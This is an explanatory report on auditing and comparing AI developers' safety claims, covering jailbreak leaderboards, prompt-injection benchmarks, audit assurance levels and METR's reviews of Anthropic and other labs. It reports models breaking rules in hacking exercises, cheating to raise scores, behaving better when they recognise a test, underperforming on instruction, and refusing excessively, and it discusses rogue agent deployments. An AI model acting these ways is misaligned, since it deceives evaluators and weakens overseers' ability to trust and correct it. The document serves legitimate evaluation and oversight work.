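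But one search on each system is a small sample. If every minute of searching had the same small chance of success, the search times for two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons (2 ÷ 41). The institute's result probably reflects a real difference, especially since the first system was broken with a known method. A twofold gap would be very weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large two-thirds of the time (2 ÷ 3). A regulator who wants to rely on search times should have several teams search each system separately.

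### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on the same day in August. This early attempt at a direct comparison broke several of the rules above, as both companies acknowledged.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the other could finish its tests. The results therefore describe the models' own behavior rather than the protection customers got. Each company also knew its own models far better than its competitor's. OpenAI (2025) warned that the results weren't an "apples-to-apples" comparison, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) said in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic was looking for broad impressions.

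OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, with about 20 variations of each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But after staff reviewed the errors, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from its automatic grader. The grader often counted a refusal as a failure if the model redirected the user instead of bluntly declining, and Claude redirected users more often. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker even after allowing for these grading mistakes.

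In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had designed to make OpenAI's models break their instructions. Claude resisted them better than those models did. OpenAI had expected this, because the conversations targeted its own models' weaknesses and might have missed Claude's.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to hold about 1,250 simulated conversations, many on dangerous subjects, and had Claude score them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally cautious. The researchers also measured excessive caution, and found that o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of these extreme scenarios and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. The judge usually couldn't see which model it was scoring, but it was a Claude model, and AI judges can favour their own style.

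The most believable results are those that favored a competitor. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at following its instructions when a user tried to get around them. Neither result would support a claim to lead the industry, because only two developers took part and all the models are now out of date.

There doesn't appear to have been a second round. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of automated audit, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Others can now run similar tests without an agreement between competitors.

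### Comparisons by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023 and found a universal jailbreak in every one whose safeguards it tested. The safeguards varied widely in strength. Some recent systems could be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could also be well protected against biological misuse and much less protected against other kinds of misuse.

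The UK AI Security Institute found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most, which is a good reason to compare companies instead of assuming that the newest model is the safest.

But the institute did not identify the companies, and it says its report isn't meant to compare them. The UK government said only that protection "still varies across companies". A regulator can use these findings to reject the assumption that all frontier developers protect the public equally well, but not to check OpenAI's claim or any other developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the British institute and its American counterpart use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

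The institute has since named models in another study, covered in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If all the models had about 475 independent runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. The study tested whether models obey rules, so it can't show which company has the better weapons filter.

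The best public comparison of safeguards against misuse so far comes from FAR.AI, which tested four models under identical conditions in July for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it tested each model with 1,000 attacks that software assembled at random from published techniques and 500 that experts guided.

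| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The gap between the top and bottom pairs is too large to be luck. Even in the random search, if Gemini and Claude had been equally weak, the chance of all 18 successes being on the same model would have been about 1 in 130,000. But the test can't distinguish Claude from GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could use it to claim a lead over the other. The $14,200 is a lower bound because the search found nothing, and the true cost could be slightly or vastly higher.

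Two clean results didn't mean the models were unbreakable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking. A simple count of jailbreaks would give that narrow one the same weight as a universal one. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and says developers and governments have not agreed on one.

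Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, compares newer models on a wider range of behaviour in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 benchmarks. One measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following the hidden instructions 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed them 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

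Another benchmark measures how often models cheat to get a better score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and two Anthropic models had 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%, one of the worst results in the tracker, although a different Google model had one of the best. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reported that the 0.8% covers 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the figure must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may be less certain than it looks.

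Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which sells models that the tracker scores. Nvidia's bad result on prompt injection suggests that the partnership didn't lead to more lenient scoring of its models.

These groups still choose their own tests, but MLCommons, an industry consortium, is trying to create a standard one. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system under normal conditions and then under attack, using the same criteria. If several developers adopted it, a regulator could at least compare how much protection each product loses under attack.

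### What a test of prompts can miss

A model may behave better during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models believe nobody is watching. A comparison between two developers is distorted if one's model recognises tests more often than the other's. Kaur points out that asking more questions doesn't help, because a model that has settled on good behaviour for the test will keep it up however long the test lasts.

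This problem is more serious for some safeguards than for others. A classifier that only scores text for weapons content has little room to behave strategically, while a model that acts on its own for hours has much more. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that some models could deliberately underperform in tests when told to, but it had not caught any doing so without being told. Testers can reduce the problem by making their requests look like ordinary traffic.

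Developers also change their safeguards after a test. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas on request. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions did this much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. This improvement made the original comparison obsolete. A company could also strengthen a filter only for the testers' accounts, so a regulator should buy some accounts without revealing who they are for.

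Testers rarely get equal access to different developers' models. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators and the EU's Code, independent testing often needs at least 20 business days. Finding no problems in four days is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in 20, so a developer may look safer because it gave testers less time.

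Tests made of prompts can't measure some safeguards. A developer may ban people who keep asking about weapons, or review conversations afterwards and call the police. If it exempts testers from bans so that they can finish their work, the test will underrate its protection. Prompts also can't test how well a developer protects its model weights from theft, so a developer that does best on every test in this section could still have poor security.

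### What a regulator can conclude

A good test can support a firm statement about particular products on a particular date. The regulator should report the result with its uncertainty, the product versions, the harm tested for, how much access and time the testers had, and the number of attempts.

| Result | Wording the evidence supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A fails 0 times in 300 independent attempts and B fails 3 times | "The test did not establish a difference. A's failure rate on these requests was probably below about 1%." | "A's filter is better" or "The two filters are equally good" |
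| FAR.AI's test of July 2026 | "GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted these attacks much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5." | "OpenAI has the safest models in the industry" |
| Experts need 10 minutes for one system and seven hours for another | "The second system took these experts about 40 times as long to break." | "The second system is 40 times safer" |

Regulators can usually draw firmer conclusions from a failed test than from a passed one. A single jailbreak that other testers can reproduce disproves a claim that a filter stops every attack, even if the filter passed many earlier tests. FAR.AI makes a similar distinction with its minimum standard, a set of attacks that some developers' products already withstand. A product that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protection that a competitor has shown to be possible. If the developer of a failing product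 advertises industry-leading safeguards against those attacks, the regulator can say that the claim was false for that product when it was tested.

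## Designing an external audit

A test like FAR.AI's can show how well a product resists attack on a particular date. An external auditor also compares the company's claims with its records, its systems and what its staff say, and may discover, for instance, that an earlier test went badly and nobody published the result. Most of the design below comes from Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 plan for frontier AI audits.

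### Seven choices to make at the start

The auditor and the company first agree which claims the audit covers. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable but can produce a true but misleading finding, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor might confirm that the weapons filter works on the company's main chatbot, while a version built for one large customer runs without it. The company might also loosen the filter a month later, or keep its model weights on a poorly guarded research server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

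The auditor also needs criteria for judging a claim, which can come from the company's own policy, the law, technical standards or good practice elsewhere in the industry. Checking a claim against its own wording isn't enough, because a company that claims only to have thought about safety before a release will pass easily. Since there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI, the auditor should write down the criteria it will use before seeing any results.

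Auditors can be given different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, such as the model's written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights and the model's internal computations. Auditors may also need material from outside the model, such as training data, logs, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. For example, an auditor checking who is exempt from a filter needs the customer files rather than the weights.

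No auditor can read every log, so the auditor, rather than the company, should choose which ones to sample. Suppose 2% of the exemptions in a large file went to customers whom nobody had vetted. By the rule of three, a random sample of about 150 exemptions would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these, whereas a sample chosen by the company might include none.

To protect its secrets, the company can have auditors work on its premises or on monitored laptops, and show different auditors different parts of the material. It should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not rewrite the conclusions. If it removes passages from the published version, the auditor should state whether the cuts were reasonable.

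The auditor's opinion should set out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning, plus anything the auditor asked to see but wasn't shown. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor count a refusal of access against the company if it has no good reason for refusing. They also recommend that the board and senior executives get the full report, and that the public get a summary the auditor has confirmed is fair.

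Finally, the audit opinion needs an expiry date, or a list of changes that would cancel it. A yearly or half-yearly check is enough for governance, which changes slowly. A new training run or a serious incident requires a new review. Filter settings can change overnight, so the plan monitors them automatically.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table shows their estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

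| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to one or more systems; unredacted safety documents; sample logs; past incidents; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
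| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

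An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so almost any deliberate deception could succeed. The auditor would still catch a filter that fails basic tests, or a policy that the company's own documents plainly contradict. Brundage and colleagues count one of METR's reviews of Anthropic among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, including by rerunning some of the company's tests and checking that the model under audit is the one customers get. This can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't lying, so a hidden model or a long-running fraud could go undetected.

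An AAL-3 audit should withstand most concealment. To fool the auditors, a company would have to tamper with the monitoring or collude with others. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

AAL-4 is for cases where the audited party may spend heavily on cheating, such as an AI agreement between the United States and China. Several separate teams would check the same facts, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Even so, the auditors could miss a way of cheating that nobody had thought of.

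Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They set no date for requiring AAL-3 or AAL-4. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

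AAL-1 is probably too weak to check a company's claim that it leads the industry in safety. The company has a commercial reason to exaggerate, so an auditor shouldn't have to take its word.

### Lessons from other industries

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can routinely review a company's most sensitive records. It also shows the risk of auditors depending on their clients. Enron, the American energy company brought down by an accounting scandal, paid the firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing a lot of income if it upset Enron, and it was auditing work it had helped design.

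The American aviation regulator let Boeing do so much of the checking that the company certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors have to be independent third parties with enough expertise to challenge the company.

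Food safety and computer security offer more encouraging lessons. Farmers, processors and government inspectors each test milk separately, so one may catch contamination that another misses. Companies also hire security specialists to break into their networks and then help fix the weaknesses, which suggests that an auditor can attack a company's safeguards and still work well with its staff.

AI assessment looked undeveloped compared with audits in older industries when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025. Most assessors had no more access than the public, rarely got more than a few weeks, and worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Older industries are still an incomplete model, because financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud and accountants work with standards that frontier AI doesn't yet have.

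### Did the company follow its policy, and is the risk low?

A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own policy, while a substantive audit checks whether the risk is as low as the company says. A company can pass the first and fail the second, for example if it follows a policy that is too weak.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance illustrates the difference between procedural and substantive audits. Its latest evaluations, due within three months, finished three days late. Some also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A procedural auditor would record both as breaches, while a substantive auditor would care much more about the second, since it can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic then extended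 the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, which was a sensible reason, but the change also meant that the same delay would no longer count as a breach.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish it.

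The substantive check is an external review of a risk report. It is mandatory only when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has passed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits so much important information that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

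Anthropic alone decides whether the first condition is met. The second is met if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust believes it is. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review even when the conditions aren't met, although that review can be private.

The first condition is badly suited to claims about biological safeguards, because a model could be dangerously good at helping to design a pathogen without being able to automate AI research. In that case, Anthropic could heavily redact its account of the risk, and no outsider would have to review the account unless the trust asked for a review.

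When a review takes place, the terms are fairly good. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust has to approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

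Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with redactions only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company can split the report among several reviewers as long as each part goes to at least one. Reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements, and say whether the redactions were justified. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

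However, Anthropic promises these reviewers only the report and some time for questions, not access to its logs or systems. They can find a weak argument, but they may not notice if the facts it relies on are wrong.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI published principles for outside assessments in September 2026. According to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), assessors would examine safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe), test biological and cyber filters with grey-box access, check the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, and investigate serious incidents. OpenAI would agree the scope and register its safety claims in advance. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* adds that several assessments could run in parallel for weeks or months.

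The first agreements followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR and the AI research groups Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, for example, will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. But none of the four assignments that ITPro describes covers the biological filters on OpenAI's products, so this phase won't test a claim about them.

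*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Apollo's terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

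The duration and access are close to AAL-2 and better than Anthropic's policy guarantees its reviewers. The rule on conversations is a weakness, because employees are often the first to know when official records are wrong. thezvi welcomes the project and the choice of partners, but argues that the project falls short of the pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

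Less is public about Google DeepMind's arrangements. Brundage and colleagues noted that the company often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, so readers can't tell how thorough the work was or whether the assessors may discuss it. When Stelling and colleagues scored its framework, the framework did not promise evaluators freedom from interference. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that Google had since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. ITPro reports that OpenAI, another signatory, presents its new assessments partly as a way of keeping that commitment.

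### Auditing "our biological safeguards lead the industry"

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence and hires an auditor to check it. The auditor would request at least these records:

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every model version and product, with its filter settings | Whether the safeguards cover everything the claim implies |
| Changes to those settings since the claim | Whether the claim is still true |
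| All internal and external test results, including abandoned tests | Whether the company published only the good ones |
| Dangerous answers that later monitoring found | How often the filter fails in real use |
| Jailbreak reports and the dates of fixes | How long known weaknesses stayed open |
| Exempt customers and the checks made on them | Whether exemptions let the wrong people through |
| Access logs and security tests for the model weights | Whether a thief could avoid the filter altogether |
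| Drafts and approvals of the sentence itself | What the company knew about its competitors when it made the claim |

The auditor would then rerun some of the tests, try new attacks, and interview both the people who run the filter and anyone who objected to the sentence. After a few months, the auditor might conclude that the filter covers every product and lets through about 0.5% of a defined set of attacks. This would confirm that the developer has a working safeguard.

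An audit of a developer's own records can't establish that its filter is the best in the industry, even if the company is honest and the audit provides a high level of assurance. The claim also depends on whether any competitor's filter lets through fewer of the same attacks. The auditor could still find that the company had no good evidence about its competitors when it published the claim. The claim would then be unsupported, even if it later turned out to be true.

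An auditor inside one company can check a comparison if the company has both things being compared. For example, Anthropic promises in its policy to keep its weapons filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier generation of the same safeguard. If the company has kept the old filter, an auditor can test the old and current filters against the same attacks.

### Three ways to establish rank

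One way to compare companies is to have a single auditor examine several of them. The same people would see all the evidence and could notice differences in security that no test score captures. But the auditor might reveal one company's secrets to another, even unintentionally. Assigning a separate team to each company, with a small group to compare the findings, would reduce this risk.

A single auditor would also depend heavily on each client's fees. In other fields, getting 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client is a common warning sign. An audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but on different questions, so it couldn't rank their biological safeguards from that work.

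Alternatively, each company could keep its own auditor, and all the auditors could follow a shared protocol with the same attacks, access, scoring and time limits. No auditor would see two companies' secrets. The developers would have to promise not to train on the test questions. The main difficulty is that auditors differ in skill, so a company could look safer because its auditor was worse at finding jailbreaks. Having a second auditor repeat part of each audit would show how much these differences affected the results. The test would also have to be large enough to distinguish filters with similar failure rates.

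The third remedy is to pool confidential results. Each auditor sends its figures to a regulator or another trusted body, which publishes only the companies' ranking, or whether a particular company's claim is true, so competitors never see each other's figures. This works only if the auditors followed a shared protocol, because pooling doesn't make the results of different tests comparable.

A shared protocol with pooled results is probably the best option for filters. A single auditor would probably be better for the security of model weights, because assessing it takes more judgment. Any of these arrangements can rank only the companies that take part.

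### A permanent audit team inside the company

Records can deteriorate between external auditors' visits. Many large companies therefore have an internal audit team, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI developer could set one up.

An external audit can be divided into three layers. Audits of the model, including its filters, give the most direct evidence of how dangerous it is, but they quickly go out of date as attackers find new methods. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance, such as who can override a safety decision, stay valid longest and cost least.

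Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a team that audited once a year would miss two or three releases between visits. They suggest auditing different controls on different schedules, and favour a chief auditor on the staff who can bring in outside specialists. Staff could then handle the most sensitive material while the specialists add expertise and some independence.

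For the weapons filter, an internal team could check new exemptions every quarter and make sure engineers had fixed the problems found in the last external audit. This would also help a company meet Commitment 8 of the EU Code, on responsibility for risk. But internal auditors work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders on their own. They also have no more access to competitors' filters than an external auditor does.

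### Cost, leaks and false comfort

Companies can object that a million-dollar audit is expensive for a small developer, and that careful companies would bear the expense while careless ones avoided it. Brundage and colleagues answer the first objection by matching the assurance level to the risk, and the second by calling for audits across the whole industry. The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. OpenAI already accepts about 20% computing overhead for its new monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Qualified auditors and the time of the company's own safety staff are probably scarcer than money.

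The objection about leaks is stronger. Each auditor who can see model weights or the details of a weapons filter is another person a spy could bribe or hack. The risk is lower if auditors work on site, see only the material they need and are liable for breaches. Software can also let auditors test a model without seeing its secrets or showing the company their questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These protections can't yet rule out a leak, which is a good reason not to demand white-box access for claims that an auditor can check without it.

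An audit can also give false comfort. The public tends to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Customers could likewise read too much into a three-week AAL-1 review of an AI company. A company could also learn to satisfy the auditor's checklist without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing these risks by stating the assurance level on every opinion, letting auditors go beyond the checklist, and withdrawing the opinion when the system changes. The contract could also forbid the company from advertising the audit without stating its scope, level and date.

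## What outside reviewers have found, and how independent they were

Outside groups have carried out parts of such an audit, and METR did most of the reviews described here. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023 and labels 19 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). METR's assessments of the large American developers therefore all depended on the companies' cooperation.

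### Two early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Sabotage risk is the danger that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its review covered the absolute risk from these two models and didn't consider whether a competitor's models were safer.

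In a review dated 8 May, METR was much more critical of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

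METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented, so Anthropic may have been right about the risk without presenting enough evidence for it.

Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response. METR wrote a second review to reflect those changes, but recommends that readers use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions and shared a draft of an internal review. Anthropic had made no redactions that it asked METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never published, such as internal tests and monitoring,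 so outsiders still could not easily check it.

### Four companies and no comparison

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

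METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had given companies that right.

The report is much less useful for checking who leads the industry. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and let them redact or anonymise private information about themselves. It mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main findings.

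Until it approved the use of its information, any company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, readers wouldn't know. That option protects the companies with the most to hide, although fewer companies might have taken part without it. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules next time.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

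METR's most detailed study of a single developer, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards for the next model. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff involved added up to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't test those models itself and hadn't asked to, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

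METR's central judgment is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous in this judgment, which covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

The public part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, a research group. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. If they had gained 10 points a year before and 19 a year since, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9. The estimates vary widely:

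| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
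| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The September figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models. An outsider who looked only at released models could have argued that there was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

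The confidence interval also makes the main estimate look more certain than it is, because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. As for the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. There is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled.

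METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) wasn't the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

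Staff also guessed in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for another model. METR gave the polls very little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted those answers too.

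Two facts make it less likely that METR simply found what somebody wanted it to find. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR also gave Anthropic an awkward result about its August risk report, described below. Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but doing so wasn't against its interest, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may well like to hear that its research is speeding up.

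### What Anthropic removed and what readers can still check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its redaction rights to cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts included intermediate measures of progress, forecasts, details of possible bottlenecks, and estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods that produce better models with the same computing power). METR also couldn't publish a full description of the data it had seen.

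METR didn't see everything either. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. A planned check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but the company dropped it midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. That check was probably the part of the study most relevant to a claim that Anthropic takes safety more seriously than its competitors do.

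Readers can still check some of the work. Anyone can repeat the benchmark tests on released models, and METR's alternative analyses show how much the answer depends on its assumptions. METR's chart also includes the unreleased models, so readers can see how much those change the trend. The three newest finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them in much the same form, outsiders can then check whether their scores were accurate.

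The 80% attributed to AI is much harder to check, because METR weighed the competing explanations partly with evidence that Anthropic redacted. The same is true of METR's finding that no significant bottleneck would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, since its view changed several times as it received more detail. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it too.

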